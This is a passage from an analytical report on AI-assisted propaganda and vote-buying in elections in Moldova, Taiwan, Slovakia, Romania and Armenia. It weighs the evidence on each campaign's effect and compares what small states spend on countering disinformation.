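| Vote-buying, 2024 | $39 million | No |
| Telegram activists, 2024 | €1.8 million | Partly |
| Telegram activists, January to May 2025 | €1 million | Partly |
| Shor's payments to the Heart of Moldova party | €1.2 million | No |
| Online promotion of the Moldova Mare party, 2025 | Over €500,000 | Only the making of the advertisements |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, April to July 2025 | €45,000 | Only the making of the advertisements |

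According to leaked data that Kaňuchová describes, 134 activists ran Telegram channels that posed as local news for Moldovan towns. In 2024 their pay was about 5% of the combined spending on activists and vote-buying. Martinescu's ledgers also put media work at about 5%, though they come from a different part of the network's accounts. Under the formula from the discussion of costs, a 90% cut to a 5% share would save the sponsor 4.5% of the total. This overstates the saving, because the activists' pay also covered distributing the material.

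The reported sums for 2025 come to about €2.7 million, and the activists' pay makes up just over a third of that. The share looks much larger mainly because no one has published a total for vote-buying that year. Moldova's intelligence service warned that Russia could send in up to $100 million in cryptocurrency. If Russia spent close to that amount, the activists' share would fall to about 1%.

The activists' pay suggests that content was not scarce. In early 2025 they earned an average of about €1,500 a month, nearly twice Moldova's average gross wage, though a chatbot could have written every post. The network may have been paying for loyalty and secrecy, or someone may have been inflating the bills, which is common when a distant sponsor pays contractors.

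Even the online spending was large by Moldovan standards. All the parties and candidates together declared €2.7 million of campaign spending in 2025, and PAS declared €0.9 million. Shor's network had paid its Telegram activists more than that before the campaign began.

### What the state did

To prepare for a repeat of 2024, Moldova's parliament widened the legal definition of electoral corruption and raised the penalties in June 2025. ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova Parliamentary Elections 28 September 2025* (2026), the final report of election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gives the fullest account of what followed.

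The authorities put most of their effort into stopping the flow of money. Between mid-July and mid-October, police and prosecutors made 848 searches, detained 122 people and opened 20 criminal cases. In September they seized cash and lists of protesters showing how much each was owed, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldova before elections* (2025). Days before the vote, they arrested 74 people over an alleged plan to start riots. A court had already sentenced Evghenia Guțul, Gagauzia's governor and an ally of Shor, to seven years in prison for channelling Russian funds to his party. Many people told observers that the new penalties deterred vote-buying.

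The state had far less power over online content. During the campaign, its agencies sent platforms about 1,000 requests to remove material, most of which the platforms did not act on. Moldovan officials told the observers they had little bargaining power, partly because their market is so small. The police agreed with TikTok to cut the time for blocking suspicious accounts from three days to three hours, but Telegram ignored their requests, according to EDMO.

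Volunteers and researchers helped counter foreign manipulation. DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova's 2025 elections* (2025) describes joint monitoring by more than thirty organisations, which issued 22 alerts. Moldovan and Romanian groups reported over 12,500 posts, accounts and networks to the platforms, which acted on fewer than half of them.

The intelligence service could also block websites without a court order. It blocked more than 85 in the first nine months of 2025, including 22 on the day before the vote. Most of them carried MD24, an online television service with ties to Shor, or an internet service that relayed Russian channels.

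Sandu and her ministers repeatedly warned voters about Russian interference but were less good at answering specific rumours. When a rumour spread that routine military call-up papers were connected with the war in Ukraine, officials denied it to journalists but posted little or nothing on the defence ministry's website or social media, leaving voters few official sources to check.

### Did the defence go too far?

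The most disputed measures came in the last two days of the campaign. On 26 September the election commission removed Heart of Moldova's candidates from the Patriotic Bloc's list after a court restricted the party's activities. The same day it cancelled the registration of Moldova Mare, citing foreign funding and voter bribery. The Supreme Court rejected Moldova Mare's appeal a few hours before the polls closed.

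The courts heard appeals from both parties, but ODIHR concluded that the timing limited their right to an effective remedy and fell short of international standards. It also objected that websites were blocked without a judge's approval or a public list, and to the secrecy around requests to platforms. Parliament had changed the electoral law after calling the election, which European guidelines advise against. The governing majority had nominated five of the election commission's nine members, and the observers thought some of the commission's contested decisions followed party lines. Some opposition politicians complained that campaigns against disinformation treated disagreement with the government as a threat to peace.

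The justice ministry argued that waiting would do more harm, because Heart of Moldova's illegal activity posed an imminent risk of irreparable damage to democracy. The Supreme Court accepted the intelligence service's information that the party had received about €1.2 million from Shor's organisation. The judges held that a plausible case and a serious danger are enough to justify a temporary measure, without proof beyond doubt.

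That is a reasonable standard for freezing a bank account, but removing a party two days before an election is permanent in practice. ODIHR recommended suspending such penalties until the party has had its appeal. That rule could let a party with illegal money into parliament. This happened with another party, Democracy at Home, in the same election. The commission found that it had broken the funding rules badly enough to justify exclusion, but received the complaints only on election day. The Constitutional Court confirmed the party's seats.

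Local observers disagreed about how much all this harmed the vote. Promo-LEX (2025) found the election competitive, with a wide choice of parties, but the Civic Coalition for Free and Fair Elections (2025), a network of Moldovan organisations, called it "partially free and partially fair". Martinescu and Dima (2026), who spent months documenting Russian interference, accept in *Moldova’s 2025 parliamentary elections* that tighter controls on information can undermine the democratic rules they are meant to protect.

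### Why did the pro-EU side win?

Nobody can say how many votes PAS lost because of AI videos. The simplest explanation is that AI propaganda failed, since PAS kept its majority despite an unprecedented amount of it, and Undercut and the Pravda network drew little engagement. But PAS fell from 63 seats in 2021 to 55, and it won only about 43% of the votes cast inside Moldova. Roughly 278,000 people voted abroad, and 79% of them chose PAS, according to Good Authority's *Despite Russian meddling, Moldova’s pro-Europe party wins a majority* (2025). Any government would have lost some votes because of high energy prices and inflation.

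Political scientists Isabelle DeSisto and Grigore Pop-Eleches, who wrote the Good Authority article, surveyed 739 Moldovans online in the week before the vote. Among people over 40, frequent users of TikTok, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte were more likely to vote for pro-Russian parties, even after the researchers allowed for language, region and education. Younger people rarely supported those parties, however much they used social media. The survey cannot show that the platforms changed anyone's mind, because people who already favour Russia may spend more time on pro-Russian channels.

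Another possibility is that AI propaganda was a real threat and Moldova's defences stopped it. There is much better evidence that these defences worked against vote-buying than against propaganda. Police raids and tougher penalties probably reduced vote-buying, but most of the material that officials reported to the platforms stayed online. Public warnings may have made voters more sceptical, though nobody measured this.

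The remaining explanation is that AI mattered little compared with cash. The evidence for this is strong for 2024, when paid supporters were the main expense and the pro-EU side won the referendum by only about 10,500 votes. In 2025 the state made vote-buying riskier, the network moved towards online work, and the pro-EU side won more comfortably. This is what one would expect if cash was more effective than AI. But voters decide different questions in a referendum and a parliamentary election, and the total spent on votes in 2025 is unknown.

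Too much changed between the two votes for one result to show the effect of each change. The government also had its own advantages. Shortly before the election period, it announced payments of €51 for each of 295,000 pupils, which ODIHR considered lawful but possibly unfair. Martinescu also argues that the campaign mainly aimed to make people tired and cynical about elections, rather than to win them over. If so, the seat count is a poor measure of its success.

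AI most likely gave the campaign more videos, more fake accounts and a faster recovery after removals, for a small part of its budget. AI probably had little effect on the vote, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a shift of a percentage point or two.

### The party that polls missed

A point or two can decide whether a small party wins seats. Democracy at Home, led by Vasile Costiuc, polled at about 1.8% to 3% before the election, but it passed the 5% threshold and won six seats. About 1.6 million people voted, so the gap between 3% and 5% was about 32,000 votes.

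Costiuc's support on TikTok was partly artificial. Expert Forum found 17 accounts that posted 417 videos promoting him in one week and drew a million views. Most of these accounts had many followers in common, which suggests somebody was coordinating them. Martinescu and Dima found at least 337 duplicates among 2,171 posts from a wider set of accounts around Costiuc. The videos contained stories of struggling farmers and evicted families, and appeals to viewers to repost the videos and open new accounts.

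None of this shows that AI produced the surge. Copying a script across accounts doesn't require AI, and a campaign with good AI tools would have varied the wording. Costiuc also had help from outside TikTok, including support from AUR, a far-right Romanian party. His party declared spending only €10,474, and the election commission later cut off its public funding for illegal and undeclared financing. The Supreme Court upheld that decision.

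The pollsters may have underestimated Costiuc, because Moldovan polls have a poor record and many voters decide late. But a coordinated network on one platform may also have been enough to bring his party into parliament. PAS won four seats more than a bare majority. If it had won five fewer, his six members could have helped decide who governed Moldova.

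## What do Taiwan, Slovakia, Romania and Armenia show?

In Moldova, vote-buying, police work and AI videos all changed between one vote and the next, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. These factors combined differently in four other cases. Taiwan has faced the heaviest documented use of AI. In Slovakia, one fake recording appeared two days before a close election. Romania's top court annulled a presidential vote over a TikTok campaign, and Armenia re-elected a government that Russia wanted out of power.

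### Taiwan's official counts

In April 2025 the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, told lawmakers that it had detected more than 500,000 "controversial messages" since January. It added that China was using generative AI to help write and spread them. The Bureau did not say how many of the messages AI had generated.

The Bureau counted about 1.3 million false or disputed items in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 it counted more than 2.5 million, or roughly 9,000 a day, a rise of about 48%, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). In the same month Taiwanese officials accused China of using AI more widely to manipulate election information, according to EFE's *Taiwán denuncia que China está usando IA para “influir” en elecciones locales* (2026).

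These counts are weak evidence about AI and only fair evidence about China. A "disputed" item may be an opinion that some Taiwanese people sincerely hold. The Bureau answers to the government that most of the messages attack, and better detection software would raise the total even if China did nothing new. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the counts don't measure how many people the messages reached.

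### What the GoLaxy papers prove

The best evidence of how a Chinese contractor plans such work comes from 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to the files to Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University. Goldstein at first took them for spam, and Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist also at Vanderbilt, was sceptical too, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The files became public that August. Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group, later analysed the material on Taiwan, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises its findings.

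GoLaxy's Taiwan database held 170 detailed profiles of politicians, covering their careers, homes, education and religion. It also had entries on 75 parties, including their attitudes to China, and on more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. Another part held about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every resident. The company's American files covered a much smaller part of society, mainly members of Congress, officials, journalists, academics and companies. Taiwan is small enough for a contractor to hold a file on nearly everyone, although collecting such records does not require generative AI.

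Other pages describe the company's plans for the data. One project would sort the people named in at least 50,000 news articles into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective" groups, with at least 1,000 key people in each, so that operators could use them in divisive campaigns. Another would create at least 100 virtual personas able to chat in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, often called Taiwanese. A weekly report from late 2023, some six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, tracked 634,448 pieces of online content and compared the parties' messages. The client list includes the Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

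The documents are good evidence of surveillance and intent, but poor evidence of what GoLaxy did to Taiwanese voters. Much of the material is a sales pitch, and a contractor who wants funding has reason to exaggerate. The 100 personas were a plan, and accounts of the leak differ on how far it had gone. The Record describes the personas as already at work in Taiwan, whereas Vanderbilt University (2025) says only that they were "apparently deployed". For the 2024 election, the AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists only that GoLaxy reportedly recommended messages to weaken the ruling party, and these may never have been posted.

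GoLaxy denied the allegations to *The New York Times*, while pages disappeared from its website, including a section on its government relations. The deletions look suspicious, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company. Doublethink Lab attributes four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence, far fewer than the hundreds of automated accounts in the sales material. According to the documents, building convincing accounts in large numbers is a bottleneck. That fits the evidence on costs, which suggests that AI has made it cheap to produce text but not to build an audience.

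Personal profiles may also be less useful for persuasion than the pitch implies. In the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to each person barely made them more persuasive. A database like GoLaxy's could be more useful for deciding whom to smear, court or threaten, none of which requires a more persuasive message.

### Crowding out rather than deceiving

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) were in Taiwan during the 2024 campaign. Between 20 December 2023 and 19 January 2024, they interviewed 35 people there, including fact-checkers, journalists, officials, researchers and others who track manipulation. They also interviewed 37 people in India, including consultants and influencers who make political content with AI. Their study, *Generative Propaganda*, is separate from Wack and colleagues' work on DC Weekly, which has the same title.

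Defenders in both places had expected a wave of deepfakes, but few arrived. To describe what appeared instead, Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. Deepfakes are only one of the four resulting types, the hidden attack. A TikTok filter that made users look like an angry, scolding presidential candidate was an obvious attack, meant to mock the candidate without anyone needing to believe it was real.

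In Taiwan, interviewees worried most about what Daepp and colleagues call distortion, meaning efforts to amplify some stories and distract people from others. Just before the vote, for example, a mistranslated government alert described a satellite launch as a missile. A flurry of posts followed, and AI varied their wording slightly so that they looked like the reactions of many different people. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the tactic to attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with requests. The posts did not have to be false, and Tim Niven, a disinformation researcher, told the team that only some of the material could be judged true or false.

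AI also weakened one of Taiwan's defences. China writes in simplified characters and Taiwan in traditional ones, and conversion mistakes used to expose mainland operators. Language models make fewer of these mistakes. Ethan Tu, who founded the Taiwanese online forum PTT, described accounts that argued on the forum in Chinese while arguing about American politics in fluent English, at a speed few real users could match.

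Daepp and colleagues interviewed no one in Taiwan who made such content, so their account of Chinese operators' motives relies on what defenders inferred. The researchers concede that some conclusions may lean too heavily on India. The interviews are also almost three years old, and good video tools were far less common then.

### Taiwan's elections of November 2026

BBC Verify and *The Reporter*, a Taiwanese investigative outlet, found more than 500 fake AI videos attacking the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in the year before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026 (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數!BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, a Chinese-language summary). Most carried the same watermark or came from accounts with the same name. Together the videos drew tens of millions of views, over half of them in the four months before the vote.

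Many of the videos were the kind of mockery Daepp and colleagues describe. They showed President Lai Ching-te in a McDonald's uniform and former president Tsai Ing-wen doing a pop dance. Others were meant to deceive. The most widely shared placed the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei and a long-standing critic of Beijing, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and went to court, and fact-checkers found through forensic analysis that the video was a deepfake, according to Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026).

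The evidence of a Chinese link is circumstantial but of several kinds. Some of the accounts had ties to a Chinese company that Taiwan's security agency had previously accused of influence work. Many claimed to be Taiwanese but still had the old giveaways: they slipped into simplified characters, gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong, and posted mostly during office hours.

Officials had meanwhile been watching Threads, a text-based Meta platform popular in Taiwan, and flagged nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta as part of a suspected Chinese campaign, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Meta removed the accounts, and officials also alleged that 2,150 AI videos had targeted the vote, according to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026). The fake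 personas began with food, pets, celebrities and suggestive pictures before turning to politics, according to Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*.

That patience seems to have brought the accounts more views. In December, Doublethink Lab estimated that posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had drawn more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That averages over 250,000 views per account, far more than Spamouflage, China's older network, usually got. The estimate doesn't show how many different people saw the posts or whether they lived in Taiwan.

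Not every Chinese campaign relied on AI. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a network that Meta removed and reported on in March. The network posed as local advertisers, spent about $15,000 on advertisements and seems to have been run by hand. On a Chinese content farm, however, researchers found a post in which the operators had mistakenly left an instruction to an AI tool, asking for a short article in traditional characters for readers in Taiwan. The operators deleted it within two minutes, but it remained in the editing history.

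The DPP, the party under attack, did well. It went from 5 to 10 of the 22 city and county leaderships and won 48.0% of the vote to 46.9% for the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). Shen lost Taipei by about eight points, but the DPP had not won the city since 1994 and observers had at first seen Shen as a long shot, according to Wu's *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026). The fake videos also flattered the KMT's candidate in Kaohsiung, Ko Chih-en, who lost by seven points.

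The campaign may still have had an effect. Local elections depend on welfare, the economy and the candidates, and the DPP might have done even better without the videos. Two races were so close that courts began recounts, with 357 votes between the leading candidates in Hualien and 173 in Yunlin. Nobody has shown that fake content decided either race, but with margins that small, almost any factor could have.

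In *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026), several experts said that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even if it doesn't change votes. In mid-October one Taiwanese politician insinuated that Shen's online supporters were paid propagandists. Once voters know that fake supporters exist, a politician can dismiss real ones as fake without China doing anything more.

### Slovakia's fake recording

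Slovakia, with about 5.4 million people, voted on 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was made with AI.

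The fake audio spread during the 48-hour campaign silence that Slovak law imposes before a vote, so media and politicians could say little in reply. Meta's policy on manipulated media at the time covered fake video but not fake audio. Smer, whose leader Robert Fico had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, then won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

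That is unlikely, because the gap was about 148,000 votes out of just under three million. For the recording alone to account for it, roughly 74,000 people, or one voter in 40, would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer in two days. If it only kept Šimečka's supporters at home, it would have had to stop twice as many from voting. Smer had also led most polls for much of the year. Exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia ahead fuelled the idea of a sudden swing, but pollsters survey people after they have voted, so these polls can't show that anybody changed their mind in the last two days.

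In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a study for a Harvard journal on misinformation, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that focusing on one recording hides why many Slovaks were receptive to pro-Russian claims. They point to low trust in institutions and to politicians who spread such claims. In a 2023 survey by GLOBSEC, a Bratislava think tank, only 40% of Slovaks held Russia mainly responsible for the war in Ukraine, the lowest share among the eight countries surveyed. Voters were also tired of the quarrelling coalition that had governed since 2020.

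The recording's content and timing are well documented, but little else about it is. Nobody has published proof of who made it. During the same silence period, Russia's foreign intelligence chief accused the United States of interfering to help Progressive Slovakia, which suggests that Russia and the recording's maker shared an interest, but not that Russia made it. No reliable figure exists for how many people heard the clip, since it spread partly through private messages. The clip quite possibly shifted a few thousand votes, but no public evidence supports a shift of 148,000.

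### Romania's annulled election

Romania has about 19 million people, far more than Moldova. Its case suggests that online shocks can harm larger states as well as tiny ones, and that AI isn't always the cause.

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent critical of NATO, came first in Romania's presidential election with 22.9%. Most polls had put him in single figures, and he declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It relied largely on intelligence documents that the president had declassified on 4 December.

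Those documents describe paid or organised promotion on TikTok. About 25,000 accounts became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user gave about $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. Influencers also took money to post under neutral slogans about the ideal president, while commenters steered their followers to Georgescu. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, examined the case in 2025 and focused on the same techniques. The operators flooded comment sections with keywords so that TikTok's recommendation system would treat the topic as popular, and used influencers who may not have known whom they were helping.

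TikTok's conduct also mattered. Romanian authorities complained that it had marked other candidates' videos as election material but not Georgescu's, which let his spread more widely. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company that December.

AI plays a small part in this record. The court's ruling refers to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but the declassified papers mainly concern accounts, payments and recommendations. Software may have written some of the comments. Romania's problem would have been much the same if people had written them all, because the campaign depended mainly on coordinated accounts and a recommendation system that could be gamed.

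It is harder to establish that a foreign state directed the campaign than that manipulation took place. The documents compare the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but give no proof that Moscow ordered it, though prosecutors later blamed Russia too. Some of the promotion came from within Romania. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him.

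Georgescu also had genuine support, because inflation was high, the two governing parties were unpopular, and many people wanted a candidate from outside politics. Online promotion probably helped them find him, but it's unclear how many of his 2.1 million votes depended on it.

Tens of thousands of people protested against the annulment in Bucharest in January 2025, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a security conference in Munich that Romania had cancelled a vote on flimsy suspicions. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, concluded that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, and should spell out the violations and the evidence. If a government cannot publish its evidence, voters have to trust the institutions that the campaign has just attacked.

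Georgescu was barred from the repeat election in May 2025, and the nationalist George Simion won 41.0% in the first round. Simion and Georgescu together had won 36.8% in November 2024. The pro-EU candidate, Nicușor Dan, won the run-off with 53.6%, on a turnout of about 65%. The annulment therefore did not drive voters away from the polls or shrink the nationalist vote. It is impossible to say how much of the rise in that vote came from anger at the court, since Simion was also the only major nationalist candidate left.

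### Armenia's election of June 2026

Armenia, with about three million people, belongs to a Russian-led military alliance but has been moving towards the European Union. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's party won the parliamentary election on 7 June 2026 with 49.8% of the vote, according to iefimerida's *Πώς είδε ο κόσμος τις εκλογές στην Αρμενία* (2026). RFE/RL's *Pashinian Wins In Armenia, But No Super-Majority* treats the result as a firm rebuff to Russian efforts to derail his pro-Western policy. But the party fell short of a two-thirds majority, which will complicate a US-brokered peace process with Azerbaijan.

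After the election, a Russian network known as Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, began spreading fabricated stories about France and Armenia, using fake leaks and forged media content, according to *Bot network spreads election disinformation* (2026). The stories came too late to change the result, but they may have aimed to make the new government look like a French client, at home or abroad. Fake leaks and forged news reports can be made without AI, though the same network has used free AI tools heavily elsewhere.

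Other causes explain the outcome better than anything online. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took control of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region with an Armenian population, while Russian peacekeepers stood by, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Many Armenians concluded that the alliance with Russia had failed them. A campaign for closer ties with Moscow would have found that belief hard to overcome, however many cheap videos it produced.

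Armenia has the least evidence of the four cases. The result is clear, but there is no public measure of how many Armenians saw foreign content before the vote, or of how much of it was AI-generated. The EU's count of 18 incidents against Armenia in 2025 also predates the campaign. A Russian failure in Armenia is therefore weak evidence about whether AI propaganda works.

### Beyond Europe and East Asia

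There is little sound evidence on AI campaigns against other small states. The Solomon Islands, a Pacific country with fewer than a million people, is among the better-studied targets. Around its April 2024 election, Russian and Chinese state media pushed an unfounded story that the United States was plotting unrest there, according to researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. That campaign used articles and official outlets, and AI had no visible role.

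Small states are usually the targets of such campaigns, but in a better-documented African case the campaign supported one. In 2024 researchers at Clemson University identified 464 accounts on X that had posted more than 650,000 messages supporting Rwanda's government, many of them written with ChatGPT. The accounts drowned out critics and defended Rwanda's conduct in the war in neighbouring Congo. Rwanda is poor and has about 14 million people, so cheap AI-generated text evidently helps smaller states run such campaigns as well as exposing them to attack.

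### The cases side by side

Political damage did not rise with the use of AI. Romania suffered the most, from a campaign built mostly on paid promotion, while the party that AI videos attacked most heavily, which was in Taiwan, gained ground. Reach does not explain the outcomes either. The 93 million views that FACT counted in Moldova come to about 39 per resident in three weeks, compared with roughly one per resident for the 100 Threads accounts in Taiwan. Yet the targeted party in Moldova lost seats but kept its majority, and the one in Taiwan doubled the number of local posts it held. The two view counts cover different platforms and periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

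| Case | Suspected sender | Main use of AI | Known reach | Other likely causes of the result | Evidence on AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova, 2025 | Russia and Shor's network | TikTok videos and comments | Over 93 million views | Police action, votes from abroad, energy prices | Good on output, weak on votes |
| Taiwan, 2026 | China | Mocking and fake videos, personas | Tens of millions of views | Local issues, candidates, party strongholds | Good on output, weak on votes |
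| Slovakia, 2023 | Unknown | One fake recording | Unknown | Fatigue with the last coalition, views of the war | Weak, and a decisive effect is unlikely |
| Romania, 2024 | Russia, according to prosecutors, with some domestic money | Little documented | About 25,000 active accounts, total views uncertain | Inflation, unpopular governing parties, TikTok's recommendations | Very weak |
| Armenia, 2026 | Russia | Unclear | Unknown | Loss of Nagorno-Karabakh, distrust of Russia | Very weak |

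## How much defence can a small state afford, and who helps?

None of the cases from Moldova to Armenia shows how many votes a campaign changed. Governments publish at least some of their budgets, so the defender's spending is easier to establish. In 2025 Moldova approved 12.25 million lei, about €610,000, for its agency against disinformation. The Telegram activists in Ilan Shor's network cost €1 million in the first five months of that year.

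The comparison is a little unfair, since Moldova's police and prosecutors did much of the defending and have their own budgets. But the agency is the part of the state that monitors foreign campaigns online, where AI has cut the attacker's costs most.

### Staff and budgets

Moldova's parliament created the Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation by a law of July 2023. Its planned size has varied. The law provided for 24 employees (European Audiovisual Observatory), the first plan gave it 35 and a 2024 budget of 20 million lei (Moldova 1, *Moldova's Disinformation Center*), and a presidential decree set the limit at 29 (Moldpres, *Moldovan President gives green light to Center for Strategic Communication*). Dumitru Barbalat, an economic analyst, claims that the Centre actually had 11 managers and only two other employees (Fomin, *Patriot Center has 11 managers and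 2 staff, economist claims*), but nobody has confirmed this.

The Centre's spending is also uncertain. Rudenco, in *Strategic Communication Center sent nearly 1,000 reports to META and Google*, reports that the 2025 budget was 8.47 million lei at the end of the year, with 88.4% of it spent. But 8.47 million is only 69% of the approved 12.25 million, so the government may have cut the budget during the year. Whichever budget figure is used, the Centre spent between about €370,000 and €540,000.

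Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022. With 10.6 million people, Sweden counts as small only under looser definitions, but it is small next to Russia. The agency cost 172.4 million kronor in 2025 and had 86 employees at the end of that year, up from 49 three years earlier, according to its annual report (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, *Årsredovisning 2025*, 2026).

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigated the Romanian campaign on TikTok, is an example of how a large state defends itself. It was set up in 2021, has had roughly 50 staff in recent years, and is funded from the budget of the prime minister's security secretariat.

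| Agency | Began | Staff | Annual budget | Staff per million people | Budget per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova's Centre | 2023 (law) | Up to 29 | €0.61 million (approved, 2025) | Up to 12 | €0.25 |
| Sweden's agency | 2022 | 86 | €15.6 million (spent, 2025) | 8 | €1.50 |
| France's VIGINUM | 2021 | About 50 | No separate figure | 0.7 | No separate figure |

France has almost 30 times as many people as Moldova, but VIGINUM has less than twice as many posts as the Centre. This is consistent with most of the cost of defence being fixed. The agencies' tasks differ, though. VIGINUM detects foreign interference online, while the Swedish agency also trains officials, funds research and runs exercises. The Swedish agency's operational side accounted for 55% of its costs.

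Sweden spends six times as much per head as Moldova, but both spend roughly 0.003% of their economic output. Moldova would need over 300 million lei a year to match the Swedish agency's budget. That is twice the 151 million lei planned for its whole election commission in 2026, a figure that includes state subsidies to political parties (Radio Moldova's *Nearly half of Moldova's electoral budget earmarked for party subsidies* (2025)).

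Even the present sum has opponents. During the debate on the 2026 budget, the opposition Socialists proposed taking 150 million lei from the defence ministry, the Centre and a crisis management centre to subsidise heating and electricity (Mazur, *Fiscal responsibility vs. Populism*). The governing majority called the plan populist, but many voters in a poor country with high energy prices would see its appeal.

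Latvia and Taiwan do not fit into the table because both split the work among several agencies. In Latvia, a country of about 1.9 million, the State Chancellery coordinates communication, while the security services and the media regulator each handle part of the threat. Taiwan divides the work between its National Security Bureau, the digital ministry and a research centre on "cognitive warfare" that its Investigation Bureau opened in 2024. Volunteer fact-checkers and groups such as Doublethink Lab also contribute, but their work does not appear in any government budget. The lack of a single figure makes these systems harder to compare, but does not mean they are weaker.

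### What the money has to cover

Monitoring is the first expense. To keep one person on duty around the clock, an agency needs about five employees, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness. Moldova would need ten to cover Romanian and Russian. That is a third of the Centre's staff positions, and it doesn't include the people needed to analyse campaigns or answer journalists. Covering Gagauz as well would take five more.

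Staff cost much less in Moldova than in Sweden. The Centre's approved budget is about €21,000 per post, while running costs in Sweden are about €210,000 per full-time employee. But foreign software costs much the same everywhere. The Swedish agency says that following the current flow of information in near real time requires modern commercial tools, and in 2025 it spent 59 million kronor on bought-in services of all kinds, nearly nine times the Centre's entire budget. Donors cover part of the shortfall in Moldova. An EU mission gave the Centre an information system worth 1.58 million lei, and all donations to the Centre that year totalled about 2.07 million lei, a quarter of its year-end budget.

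*Attribution* means working out who is behind a campaign. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has far more analysts than Moldova but still could not attribute most of the incidents it recorded in 2025. Those incidents involved 10,500 social media channels and websites, according to the Social Science Research Council. An agency with 29 staff cannot trace a network that large alone, so a small state depends on foreign partners or its own intelligence service.

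*Public warning* costs little money but requires trust. After a school shooting in Örebro in February 2025, the Swedish agency's staff gave interviews asking people not to pass on unconfirmed claims. Moldova's Centre is in a more awkward position because, under its founding law, the president coordinates its work and proposes its director. The president, Maia Sandu, is also the main target of Russian campaigns and founded the governing party, so opponents can present any warning from the Centre as party politics, even when it is accurate. The European Audiovisual Observatory also reported criticism that the Centre's legal functions are vague.

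Election protection involves many more people than either agency employs. For *Mapping Election-Related FIMI Enablers and Incentives*, a study of foreign interference, Boțan, Culeac and Panainte consulted seven Moldovan bodies, including the police, the intelligence service and the office against money laundering. The Centre (Centrul pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare Dezinformării) argues in *Răspunsul statului Republica Moldova la amenințările hybride* (2026) that communication measures are not enough, and that removing the money, logistics and organisation behind a campaign also substantially weakens its propaganda. That fits the evidence from 2024 and 2025, when police action against vote-buying had clearer results than requests to platforms.

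*Media support* is the most delicate task, because a government that pays journalists can also influence them. The Swedish agency pays Fojo, a media institute, to train reporters, and the agency helps news organisations only when they ask. Sweden's *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar* (Försvarsdepartementet) makes media preparedness one of four pillars, alongside countering influence, the will to defend the country and international cooperation. Estonia's public broadcaster launched a Russian-language channel, ETV+, in 2015. Such a channel costs several million euros a year, many times the budget of Moldova's Centre.

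### Sweden's election of September 2026

Sweden's general election on 13 September 2026 tested the better-funded agency. Its staff spent much of 2025 studying how foreign actors had behaved in other countries' elections, the main subject of the 12 thematic reports they sent the government that year.

Shortly before the vote, the agency exposed about 1,200 fake accounts on X, some of them run by AI. The accounts had produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and reposts in 2025 and 2026, and X later removed them, according to Izvestia Ukraine's summary of Euronews' *Sweden is preparing for AI-powered election interference* (2026). That is about 40 items per account, which suggests the operation was small or the agency caught it early.

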